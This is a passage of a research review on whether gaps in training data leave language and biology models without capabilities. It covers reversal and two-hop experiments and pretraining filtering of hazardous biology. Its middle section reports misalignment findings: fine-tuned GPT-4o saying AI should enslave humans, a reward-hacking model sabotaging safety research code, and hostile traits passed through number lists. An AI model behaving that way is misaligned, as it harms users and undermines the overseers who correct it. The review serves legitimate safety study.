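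The claim that a model trained on nineteenth-century data can't arrive at twentieth-century physics is therefore untested. A better experiment would use the cleaner version and reward any explanation that fits the observations, whether or not it resembles what Einstein or Planck wrote.

### Othello without a quarter of the openings

Board games allow much cleaner gaps, because a program can generate as many games as researchers want and leave out exactly the ones they choose. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on 20 million random games of Othello. Its training data contained only lists of moves, such as "C5", without the board or the rules.

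Othello has four possible first moves. The researchers trained a second model on 20 million games, excluding any that began with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. They then tested it on games that did begin with C5. The model's preferred next move was illegal 0.02% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the model trained on every opening and 93% for an untrained one. It can't have memorised the test games, so it would be wrong to infer from the gap in its training data that it couldn't handle the missing opening.

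The gap was easier to overcome than it sounds because the four openings are mirror images or rotations of one another, C5 still appeared later in many games, and different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. The training data therefore contained all the parts of the missing games many times, in varied combinations. The experiment also measured only whether moves were legal, not whether the model could win.

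A similar model handled detours badly when its training routes were less varied. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models on taxi routes in Manhattan. One model learned from the shortest routes, which rarely show how to recover from a wrong turn. It gave nearly perfect directions, but its accuracy fell to about two thirds when the researchers forced detours at only 1% of turns. A model trained on random routes handled the detours far better.

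### Finding Paris from a list of distances

*Connecting the Dots* describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5 had to name a hidden city. The training data deliberately left out only the link between a meaningless label and the real city it stood for.

1. The researchers chose Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, and gave each a label such as "City 50337", with the number picked at random.
2. For each label they generated about 5,000 statements of its distance or direction from known cities, for example that City 50337 is 16,900 kilometres from Sydney. They varied the wording and added small errors to the distances, so that the model couldn't simply match a figure it had memorised.
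3. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on all 25,225 statements, going through them once. They did this ten times, with new labels and a new order each time.
4. They asked each model for the city, its country and its typical food. The prompt contained no distances, and the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.
5. They checked how often a model gave the same answers when asked about the other labels, to rule out a model that says "Paris" whatever the question.

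When asked directly, the models named the right city 56% of the time on average. They gave the right food a probability of 57% when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. Both results were well above the check in step 5. The models' estimates of distances to new, far-off cities were off by 283 kilometres on average. Their estimates were worse for cities close to the hidden one, because the training data included no short distances.

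The training data didn't name City 50337, but it contained enough information to work out which city it was. Exact distances to three known cities are normally enough to fix a point on a globe, and GPT-3.5 had learned in pretraining where cities are and what people eat there. It is wrong to infer from the gap that the model couldn't name the city, because it made the link without anyone supplying it after training. When up to 200 of the distance statements were given in the prompt instead, again without written reasoning, GPT-3.5 essentially failed.

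The same method worked for some mathematical rules. A model trained only on inputs and outputs could state that the function was x + 883. In another task the models learned from single coin flips, and the researchers could usually tell from a model's answers whether its coin came up heads 70% or 80% of the time. Distinguishing those two biases with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so no single example could have revealed the coin's bias.

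The researchers doubted that models of 2024 could do this with anything as complicated as real hazardous knowledge, and they had built their datasets to make the pattern learnable. Imran and colleagues, discussing their experiment with invented chatbots, point out that later work extended the result to a model's own behaviour. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to prefer risky gambles, using examples that never mentioned risk. When asked to describe itself, the model said it was inclined to take risks.

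### Facts that models could not turn round

If Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*, then the director of *A Journey Through Time* is Daphne Barrington. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Reversal Curse* that language models often fail to make this very easy inference. They invented people, described each in 30 differently worded sentences with the name always first or always last, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the sentences.

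When questions followed the same order as the training data, GPT-3 gave the right description 50% of the time and the right name 97% of the time. When the order was reversed, it was almost never right. It gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one, so it had not even partly learned the reverse. Smaller models and models trained with other settings failed in the same way.

The effect was weaker for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. It could identify Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but often couldn't name her son, presumably because people write about her almost entirely in connection with him.

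The claim that a fine-tuned GPT-3 can't answer the reversed question holds up. This complicates any simple rule about derivable knowledge, because the missing sentence follows from the training data in one step. Models could easily reverse the fact when it was in the prompt, but they couldn't recall the name from the description when they had only learned the fact in training. In *Connecting the Dots*, by contrast, GPT-3.5 could work back from a function's output to its input after being trained only on the forward direction. The paper speculates that the model already knew how to invert simple functions, whereas no rule leads from a film title to its director.

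Later experiments suggest that the failure comes from the way models usually train. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) had a model infer in context what its training text implied, including reversed statements, and added these inferences to the fine-tuning data. This largely fixed the problem without adding new facts. In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to fill in missing words anywhere in a text, rather than always predicting the next one. Their model was better than GPT-4o at giving the line before a given line of a Chinese poem, but much worse at giving the line after.

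### Two facts learned apart

In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 and GPT-4o on pairs of facts in separate documents, such as who an invented person married and where the spouse was born. They then asked the models where the first person's spouse was born. The models had learned each fact, but they did no better than chance at combining them when they had to answer immediately.

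The models could combine the facts if they were allowed to write out the intermediate step, or if both facts had appeared in the same training document. The claim that they were unable to is therefore scored as upheld if it is about answering immediately, but as a false inference if it is about capability, because asking a model to think step by step is one of the most ordinary forms of elicitation.

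This seems to conflict with the hidden-city experiment, in which GPT-3.5 went from a label to a country to a dish without writing out the steps. The study's 2025 revision, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, offers a likely explanation. Models failed to combine two invented facts, but succeeded when one fact was invented and the other had been learned in pretraining, as facts about French food were. Models can apparently use a fact more freely if it appeared in thousands of contexts during training than if it appeared in a few dozen sentences, because it is stored in a different form.

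Newer models are better at this. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning on natural facts* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested models on questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, answering immediately, got 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step ones right. The facts were all well known, so the result doesn't show that newer models have overcome the original failure with invented facts.

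### Functions outside the training mixture

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) ran perhaps the most widely quoted experiment supporting the argument from missing data. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, they trained small models only on numbers. Each training example was a list of inputs and outputs from a hidden function, and the model had to predict the next output. The functions came from a few families, such as straight lines and waves.

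When given a new function from a family in the training data, the models quickly identified the family and predicted the function almost as well as a model trained on that family alone. When the function was the sum of a straight line and a wave, they predicted it well if one of the two dominated but poorly if both contributed substantially, even with many examples in the prompt. They also failed on waves with much higher or lower frequencies than those in training.

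The claim holds for these models, but the result doesn't support the broader conclusion commentators drew from it, that transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, can't go beyond their training data. The models had about ten million parameters, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3. Their training data included each family of functions, but no language, algebra or anything else to suggest that functions from different families could be added together. A person with equally narrow experience might also fail.

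A 2025 experiment suggests that the missing factor was variety in the training data. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues trained similar models on linear functions from only part of the full range. Models trained on a narrow range handled only functions like those they had seen. Once the range was wide enough, the models switched fairly abruptly to a solution that worked for all linear functions, including ones far outside the training data. Whether a model could handle the kind of functions left out of its training therefore depended on how varied the rest of the data was.

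### Traits that the examples did not display

Unlike the experiments above, which tested a model's capabilities, two experiments from 2025 looked at its tendencies. In both, the fine-tuned model picked up a trait that its fine-tuning examples did not display.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole. The answers didn't mention the hole, and no example contained threats, ideology or advice on anything except code. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected, but when asked a set of open questions unrelated to code, it gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested dangerous things to a bored user. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the same questions.

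The code alone was not enough to cause this. In a control experiment, the training examples had the same faulty answers, but the user asked for insecure code to use in a security class. The model trained on them stayed almost entirely harmless. The model trained without that request seems to have generalized from the character its examples implied, someone who secretly puts a flaw in a stranger's program.

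GPT-4o had already learned that character in pretraining. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity in affected models that controlled much of the bad behaviour. In pretraining text, the same pattern was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour was enough to suppress it again.

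The score depends on which training data the claim is about. "These 6,000 examples contain no hostility, so the model will not be hostile" is a faulty inference. The same claim about everything GPT-4o had been trained on would start from a false premise, since its pretraining data surely included thousands of villains. Neither version strictly fits the definition of an argument from missing data used here, because GPT-4o could already write a threat if asked.

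The effect also appears outside artificial datasets. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating was rewarded. Once it had learned to cheat, it also tried to sabotage the code of a safety research project in 12% of trials, although its training had never rewarded sabotage.

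Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a model can pick up a preference from training data that never mentions it. They told one copy of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They filtered out everything except numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of these lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the fine-tuned copy answered "owl" more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

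Harmful tendencies passed from the first model to the second in the same way. When Betley's method had made the first model hostile, the second gave hostile answers about 10% of the time, even though the researchers had also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Neither a search nor a person reading the data would find any mention of owls or threats, because the lists contained only numbers.

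The transfer worked when both models had started from the same parameters, and generally failed otherwise. The researchers' explanation is that the numbers carry traces of how the first model's parameters differ from the shared starting point, and training on them pushes the second model in the same direction. The transfer may also be fragile, since Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* that small changes such as paraphrasing the prompts were usually enough to stop it.

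Both experiments are better evidence about traits than about skills, because a trait is a choice among things the model can already do. GPT-4.1 nano could name an owl before it was trained on numbers, so training only had to make that answer more likely. Many kinds of data can cause such a small change. Learning to write Python or to recall what happened in 1936 takes information the model doesn't yet have, and 6,000 pieces of faulty code contain very little information about anything else.

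Cloud and colleagues found one exception, in a network far simpler than a language model. They trained a small image network to recognise handwritten digits, then trained a second network with the same initial parameters to copy some of the first one's outputs on images of pure noise. Those outputs had no assigned meaning, and the second network never saw a digit or a label during training. It still recognised more than half of the digits in a standard test, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

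## Experiments that remove hazardous knowledge before training

Knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon is much harder to leave out of a dataset than Othello games that open with C5, which a program can find by checking the first move. Web pages aren't labelled as hazardous, the material overlaps with ordinary medicine, and nobody can test a model by having it make the weapon. Several teams have tried, mostly using less dangerous knowledge as a stand-in, and their results are the best evidence for the argument from missing data.

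Researchers filter hazardous material out of the data before training because safeguards added afterwards are fragile. A developer can train a finished model to refuse dangerous questions or try to make it unlearn the answers, but anyone with a copy of an open-weight model's parameters can usually undo this with further training. If the model never had the knowledge, further training has to teach it from the beginning.

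### Sorting 410 million documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, the most thorough of these experiments, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on unfiltered data and the others on filtered versions of it. The first 500 billion tokens came from about 410 million web documents, and the last 50 billion included more scientific and question-answering text.

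The filter had two stages:

1. **A word list.** A language model picked out specialist terms from about 15,000 scientific papers that experts had linked to biological threats. The researchers dropped terms that were also common in general biology, which left 6,178. About 92% of the web documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks.
2. **A classifier.** A much smaller model, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents, read the rest and estimated the chance that each one was about the hazardous topics. It rejected a document if that chance was above about 1%, so a document had to look almost certainly harmless to stay in.

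The two stages together added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word list had flagged, which was 8.4% of the web documents (about 35 million) and 9.4% of the documents in the last part of training. A weaker version used the classifier only in that last part, where it reduced the share removed to 5.0%. The researchers replaced the rejected documents with ones that the classifier had cleared, so the training data still included plenty of biology.

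The word list made many mistakes, nearly all of which were flagging harmless documents. In a test on labelled documents, it caught 98% of those about the hazardous topics, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were about those topics. More than a third of the test documents were hazardous. The share on the open web is far smaller, so most of the 35 million removed documents were probably harmless. The list presumably also missed a small share of the hazardous documents, so even the strictest filtering left some in the training data.

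### A test that rewards guessing

To measure what the models had learned, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public benchmark of 1,273 multiple-choice questions written by subject experts. The questions cover knowledge related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Researchers call the benchmark a proxy because a model that does badly on it probably lacks the more dangerous knowledge too.

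The benchmark is seriously flawed because a model can often find the right answer without knowing any biology. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%, but always choosing the longest option scores 46%. When given only the options, three other language models all got the same 405 questions right.

O'Brien and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. They dropped those 405 questions and reported results on the other 868 separately. They also made a version that gives the model each question without the options, then compared the probabilities the model assigns to the four answers. The model can't compare the options with each other in this version, but it works for only 1,076 of the questions.

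| Training data | All questions | The 405 guessable questions | The other 868 | Options hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 53% | 73% | 43% | 36% |
| Strict filter | 40% | 49% | 35% | 24% |
| Weaker filter | 41% | 57% | 34% | 27% |

The filtered models did about as well as random guessing when the options were hidden, but scored nine or ten points above chance on the 868 harder multiple-choice questions. Some of that margin may come from knowledge that got past the filter or that follows from general biology, and some may come from subtler shortcuts that the three other models hadn't used.

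Filtering did little damage to the models' other abilities. Average scores on four tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense were 56% for the unfiltered model, 56% with the strict filter and 58% with the weaker one. The researchers also checked whether the filtered models were just less used to multiple-choice questions. They trained the unfiltered model and one filtered model on nearly 99,000 more of these questions, with hazardous topics removed. Both gained about two points on the harder questions, so the gap between them seems to come from a difference in knowledge.

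A failed experiment gives another reason for caution about the test. The team added documents full of deliberate errors about biological threats to the training data, expecting the models to score even lower, but their scores often rose. False documents can't teach correct answers, so the researchers suspect that the text made the models more familiar with the subject's vocabulary and better at exploiting patterns in the test.

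### After 10,000 steps of further training

A low score after filtering could still mean that the model has the knowledge but it is hard to elicit. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models further on scientific papers about the topics they had removed. The filtering remained effective for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, while safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

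Further training on encyclopedia articles is even more informative, because the articles contained nothing about the hazardous topics. This training didn't change the filtered models' scores, but when the team had trained an unfiltered model and then suppressed its knowledge, it quickly undid the suppression. That is what one would expect if the suppressed model still had the knowledge and the filtered models didn't.

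The claim that these filtered models can't recall the hazardous material therefore stands. The result is stronger than most in this field because the researchers trained an unfiltered model by the same method for comparison and made a serious attempt to elicit the material from the filtered models.

The researchers caution that 300 million tokens is not a lot in absolute terms and is less than 0.06% of what the models had already trained on. Someone able to run a hundred steps could probably run many thousands. Good training material may be harder to get than computing power, since the benchmark and its collection of papers cost more than $200,000 to produce, but nobody has measured how much of an obstacle that is. The researchers also write that tests like theirs "can only offer a lower bound" on how badly a model could behave. If ten attempts to bring out a capability fail, an eleventh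 might succeed, and they think other methods would probably get more out of their models.

Supplying the knowledge in the prompt was enough to get around the filter. The team wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers and included the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well, as did the unfiltered model. Filtering left the models able to read about the subject, so it would be wrong to infer from the gap in their training data that they can't answer such questions when given a source.

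A safeguard added after training, which disrupts a model's internal activity on hazardous topics, did stop the filtered models from using the abstracts. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend combining filtering with other protections. But no combination they tried withstood further training combined with supplied text.

### Filtering single words

The word list and the classifier accept or reject whole documents. A page about hydroponic farming may contain one sentence about food poisoning, and a document filter can only keep that sentence or remove the whole page. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead, partly because GPT-2 had learned some French from short quotations in English pages.

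Rathi and Radford tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, because their models were too small to show any dangerous ability. A classifier labelled each token as medical or not, using the words on both sides, since "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. In one version of the method, the model still read the medical tokens but didn't learn to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaced them. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters this way and compared them with models trained on unfiltered text and models trained on text with whole documents removed.

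Their main measure is a slowdown in learning, which they calculate as follows:

1. Train unfiltered models of several sizes, and plot how well each predicts medical papers against the computation used to train it.
2. Measure how well a filtered model predicts the same papers.
3. Read off the plot how much computation an unfiltered model would need to do equally well.
4. Divide the computation used for the filtered model by that amount.

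The slowdown is the computation used to train the filtered model divided by the computation an unfiltered model would need to match it. Removing whole documents produced a slowdown of about 30 for the largest models, while replacing medical tokens with a blank produced one of more than 7,000.

A 7,000-fold slowdown means that almost all the computation spent on training the model did nothing for its ability to predict medical text, not that the model is 7,000 times worse at medicine. The exact number is also uncertain. By the usual rule that a model with twice the parameters gets twice the data, training the largest model took only about 900 times as much computation as training the smallest. An unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the largest model's computation would be smaller than any in the series, so the figure presumably depends on extending the trend line.

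Results on medical questions support the same conclusion without relying on a trend line. On two sets of medical exam questions, the largest filtered models scored about what guessing would give. They did no worse than the unfiltered model on science and other subjects, apart from a small loss in biology after token filtering. On health questions answered in their own words, the token-filtered models made errors such as describing bone cysts as "a type of bacteria", and a separate AI model rated their answers as at least ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's.

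Filtering also became more effective as the models grew. The slowdown increased with model size for both kinds of filtering, and it increased faster for token filtering. Part of this increase comes from how the slowdown is measured. Larger models need ever more computation for the same improvement in prediction, so even a constant gap in prediction would appear as a growing slowdown. But Rathi and Radford found that filtered models improved at medicine more slowly as they grew than unfiltered ones did, which the measure alone can't explain.

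### When the labels are wrong

Every filter makes mistakes. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on about 11% of tokens. When they flipped some of its labels at random, even a slightly higher error rate made filtering much less effective. They could make up for a poor classifier by filtering more aggressively, but the models then did worse on everything else.

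A classifier can also do well in testing and badly in use. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt at Anthropic to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. The researchers compared several classifiers on harmful and harmless documents written by an AI model. The best was a large language model with written instructions on what to flag. But when they used it as a second check on real training data, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained without any filter. The artificial documents were probably too unlike real web pages for the test to show reliably how well the classifier would work on real data.

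Chen and colleagues got better results from a smaller classifier trained on labelled examples. Filtering with it lowered the model's accuracy on the hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on the other tests. They call this a 33% reduction because the unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above the 25% expected from guessing, and the drop of 2.9 points is a third of that. The calculation is correct, but 33% sounds more impressive than 2.9 points. The test detected little hazardous knowledge in the unfiltered model, and the filtered one kept two thirds of it. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether further training or material in the prompt would restore the lost third.

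Their filtered model still scored clearly above chance, and nobody seriously tried to elicit this knowledge from it, so the claim that the model lacks the knowledge is untested. The same claim about O'Brien and colleagues' models has stronger support.

Another approach is to accept that some documents will be mislabeled and limit the damage. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) set aside a small part of a model for the unwanted knowledge. Documents labeled as unwanted could change only that part during training, and the researchers then deleted it by setting its parameters to zero. Unwanted documents that lacked the label could change the whole model, but they mostly changed the part set aside, apparently because the model had already begun to store related knowledge there.

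One test of the method used a model with 64 million parameters, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, was unlabeled. After the Spanish knowledge was deleted, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on fewer than a million tokens of it. If the researchers had filtered out the labeled text instead, the model would still have learned from all 144 million unlabeled tokens.

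Shilov and colleagues removed knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of general ability, their method left less knowledge of biology than filtering the training data did, but it used about 5% more computation. When they trained the models on biology again, theirs took as long to recover as a model whose training data had been filtered to remove biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

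The model did train on the unwanted material, so this isn't strictly evidence for the argument from missing data, but it shows how much a filter depends on its labels. The researchers also acknowledge that their models are far smaller than frontier systems, and that predicting biology text badly doesn't prove a model has lost a dangerous capability.

### How fast filtered models relearn

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make the removed knowledge harder to put back. They filtered medical documents out of the ordinary training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on the most clearly medical of these documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. Their largest model had just over 1 billion parameters.

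They then trained each model on medical papers until it could predict new ones as well as an unfiltered model could.

| How they trained the largest model | Medical tokens needed to catch up |
| --- | --- |
| Removing medical documents | 0.10 million |
| The same, then unlearning after training | 0.15 million |
| Removing medical tokens | 0.23 million |
| Removing medical documents, with regular steps backwards | 2.09 million |

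The new method made relearning about 20 times slower than filtering alone, and its advantage grew with model size. But every model caught up, and the filtered one needed only 100,000 tokens, about as much text as a short novel. Removing single tokens made relearning only about twice as slow as removing documents did, compared with roughly nine times as slow in Rathi and Radford's largest models.

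These results seem to conflict with those from models that resisted relearning for 300 million tokens. Most of the difference probably comes from what the researchers measured. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions about specific facts, while Glarou and Jaggi tested how well it could predict the next word of a medical paper. A model can get much better at prediction by learning the vocabulary and usual layout of such papers, without learning which drug treats which disease. The filtered models may also have started with some medical knowledge, because some medical content survives in documents that aren't mainly about medicine.

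The same gap can therefore look fragile or durable depending on the test. It is wrong to infer that a filtered model can't predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one, since so little further training was enough for it to catch up. That result is little evidence of whether the model could pass a medical exam.

### Why filtering works better on facts than on bad behaviour

Filtering has worked much less well on toxic text. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train models for safety from the start, beginning with a classifier that looks for unsafe text in the pretraining data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, this study and one by Li and colleagues both found that removing toxic or harmful text sometimes made models more vulnerable to some kinds of manipulative prompt, even after training in safe behaviour.

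O'Brien and colleagues tested two of Maini and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter models. Filtering made the model only slightly harder to retrain to help with harmful requests, and it made some manipulative prompts considerably more effective.

Both toxicity studies suggested that a model may have to understand bad behaviour to avoid it, which fits the earlier finding that models trained on less toxic text were worse at recognising toxicity. But removing hazardous biology worked well, so O'Brien and colleagues propose that this explanation applies only to propensities, such as being rude or going along with a harmful request, which don't require precise information. Scientific knowledge does require it, and that information comes from a small share of the training documents, so a filter might remove nearly all of its sources.

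The proposal matches learning theory's predictions for arbitrary facts. A model that can write ordinary English has all the words it needs for an insult, and a filter can't remove them. A more extreme example is the models that produced hostile output after fine-tuning on faulty code, since that data contained no hostility.

Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions while still answering others. The model trained with blanks in place of medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. This is evidence against the idea that a model has to know a subject before it can handle it properly. Rathi and Radford think the model only had to detect that the words were unfamiliar. Toxic text doesn't offer that clue, because it uses familiar words in toxic ways. Ignorance also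 doesn't always make a model easier to control, since the model trained after whole-document filtering refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones.

O'Brien and colleagues present their idea as speculation, and it should be treated that way for now, because they thought of it after seeing the results, which came from different models, filters and tests. A proper test would remove hazardous facts from one copy of a model and toxic text from another, then try equally hard to restore what each copy lost. The idea also leaves out skills, which are neither facts nor propensities. Working out why an experiment failed takes some specific knowledge and a lot of general reasoning, and a filter aimed at facts may leave the reasoning intact. Rathi and Radford make a related point about their classifier, which detects text about medicine and could miss text that improves a model's medical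 ability without mentioning medicine.

### From small models to frontier models

None of the published experiments used anything close to a frontier model. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once their unfiltered model could answer half of the WMDP-Bio questions. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary open-weight model from 2024 of about the same size, answered 72%. With the answer options hidden, Llama answered 46% and the unfiltered model 36%. Filtering therefore removed most of what a rather weak model knew, which doesn't establish that it would do the same to a strong one.

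Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked better with each increase in model size, which is the best reason for optimism. But their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, and they warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses, or from a handful in its prompt. In a similar result, removing translation examples from the training data hurt a model with 1 billion parameters far more than one with 8 billion. Both results may be right, because translation is largely a skill that a model can derive from other data, while medicine, the subject Rathi and Radford filtered, involves many arbitrary facts. If so, how well filtering works on larger models will depend on how much of a hazardous task consists of such facts.

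Labelling may also get harder. Rathi and Radford used AI models to decide what counted as medical, and those models were far more capable than the ones being trained. A developer training the most capable model in the world has no better one to do the labelling. Shilov and colleagues add that the number of stray examples needed to influence a model seems to stay roughly constant as models grow, so a filter that misses a fixed share of a growing dataset would eventually let too many through.

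The tests are an even weaker guide to whether a model could cause harm, because multiple-choice questions measure whether it recognises facts, whereas causing harm would involve planning, practical work and recovering from mistakes. This could make filtering look less effective than it is, since a model that lacks several necessary facts may fail at a long task even if its average score is decent. It could also make filtering look more effective than it is, because the models in these experiments answered questions from memory, while a current AI agent can search for what it doesn't know, reason at length and try again. The open-book results suggest that even a 6.9-billion-parameter model benefits greatly from being given the relevant text.

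For small models and factual recall, the argument that a model lacks a capability because the relevant data was missing from its training has held up well when the filter was strict and the test was hard to game. No published experiment has tested the argument on frontier models. A direct test would train two otherwise identical frontier models, one with the hazardous material and one without, and give both to experts with search tools and time to train them further. Some developers already filter the training data for models they release, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked that the filtering worked.

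## Released models whose developers left data out

Several developers have released models after leaving viruses, sexual images or text about weapons out of the training data, and some have called the result safe. "Safe" can mean that the released model lacks a capability, or that nobody can give it that capability later. People often treat these as the same claim, but the evidence for the first is much better.

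The difference matters little for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because customers usually can't change it, but much more for an open-weight model, because the developer can't recall the copies that other people modify. Even so, according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason to publish a model's parameters.

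Tests of a released model can use any prompt but must not change the model's parameters. A developer who has only tried prompts knows very little about what modified copies could do, because finding out whether a capability can be added requires letting a competent team modify the model.

### ESM3 and Evo 2

Some biology models learn from proteins or DNA instead of ordinary text. Biologists write both as strings of letters, so a model can learn to predict the letters much as a language model learns to predict words. The AI Security Institute, a UK government research body, notes that these models are usually open-weight and smaller than the leading language models, which makes them easier to share and modify.

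EvolutionaryScale describes ESM3-open, its open-weight protein model, as "small but powerful and safe". The *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* says that, as a safety measure, "data related to viruses has been removed from the training dataset". The developers also filtered potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what a protein does, and removed some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. This leaves open whether other proteins from those organisms stayed in. Outsiders can test the model because its parameters and code are public, but they would have to search the filtered dataset to confirm that the data is missing.

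The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, developed the DNA model Evo 2 with the chipmaker Nvidia and several universities, and trained the largest version on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. In *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), the institute announced that its scientists had kept pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data, and had "ensured that the model would not return productive answers" about those pathogens.

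In the scientific paper, *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe a narrower gap than the announcement does. They write that they excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus). They kept viruses that infect bacteria. Many human pathogens are bacteria, so the word "pathogens" in the announcement covers more than an exclusion of viruses does.

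Brixi and colleagues checked whether the exclusion had worked. They first measured Evo 2's perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a sequence badly, and found it was high on the excluded kind of virus. They then compared the model's probabilities with laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins. A model that has learned what working proteins look like should give damaging mutations a lower probability. Evo 2 did this about as well as the best comparable models for bacterial and human proteins, but its probabilities did not correlate with the measurements for proteins from viruses that infect humans.

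The lack of correlation shows that, on this test, what Evo 2 had learned from a wide range of other life, including the human genome, did not carry over to viruses. ScienceBlog reports that the team also tried to get Evo 2 to produce harmful viral proteins and described the output as "effectively random".

Outsiders can check Evo 2 more thoroughly than almost any other model of its size, because the Arc Institute published the training data as well as the parameters and code. A year after the release, people had downloaded the dataset more than 48,000 times, according to the institute's *Evo 2* update. *The time window before biological AI spreads* contrasts this with proprietary and state-controlled datasets, which can leave outsiders unsure what a model can do.

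The claim that Evo 2, as released, works poorly with these viruses therefore holds. But the evidence doesn't include a second Evo 2 trained with the viruses left in, so something else about viral sequences might explain part of the result.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) later made that comparison with ESM-2, an earlier family of protein models, using versions with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering out viral proteins made the models worse at filling in hidden parts of such proteins, predicting the effects of mutations, and predicting which distant parts of a protein end up close together when it folds. The models mostly kept their performance on other proteins. The loss was concentrated in proteins from viruses that infect humans, and it grew with model size, much as Rathi and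 Radford found when they filtered medical text.

But the loss didn't last once people could modify the models. Reversing it took more resources for larger models, but even the largest needed only modest computing power and access to relevant data. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is moderately effective and selective, but not durable. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* uses Evo 2 as an example and similarly concludes that excluding data slows or deters misuse but doesn't block it.

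These results make it likely that ESM3-open, as released, is also weak on viral proteins. But ESM-2 is a different model, so the claim about ESM3-open counts as untested. It would be wrong to infer from the missing viral data that nobody could give such a model the capability. The Arc Institute didn't claim this about Evo 2, though a reader of its announcement could easily believe it.

### Stable Diffusion 2.0

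In November 2022, Stability AI released version 2.0 of Stable Diffusion, its open-weight image generator, after removing most sexual imagery from the training data. The pictures came from LAION-5B, a public collection of links to billions of captioned images, and were filtered using an automatic detector that estimated how likely each one was to be unsafe. In its documentation for one variant, Stability AI reports a cut-off of 0.1, which it calls conservative. The filter therefore kept only pictures rated at least 90% likely to be harmless, so it must have removed many harmless ones too. Since the collection and the detector were both public, outsiders could in principle repeat the filtering.

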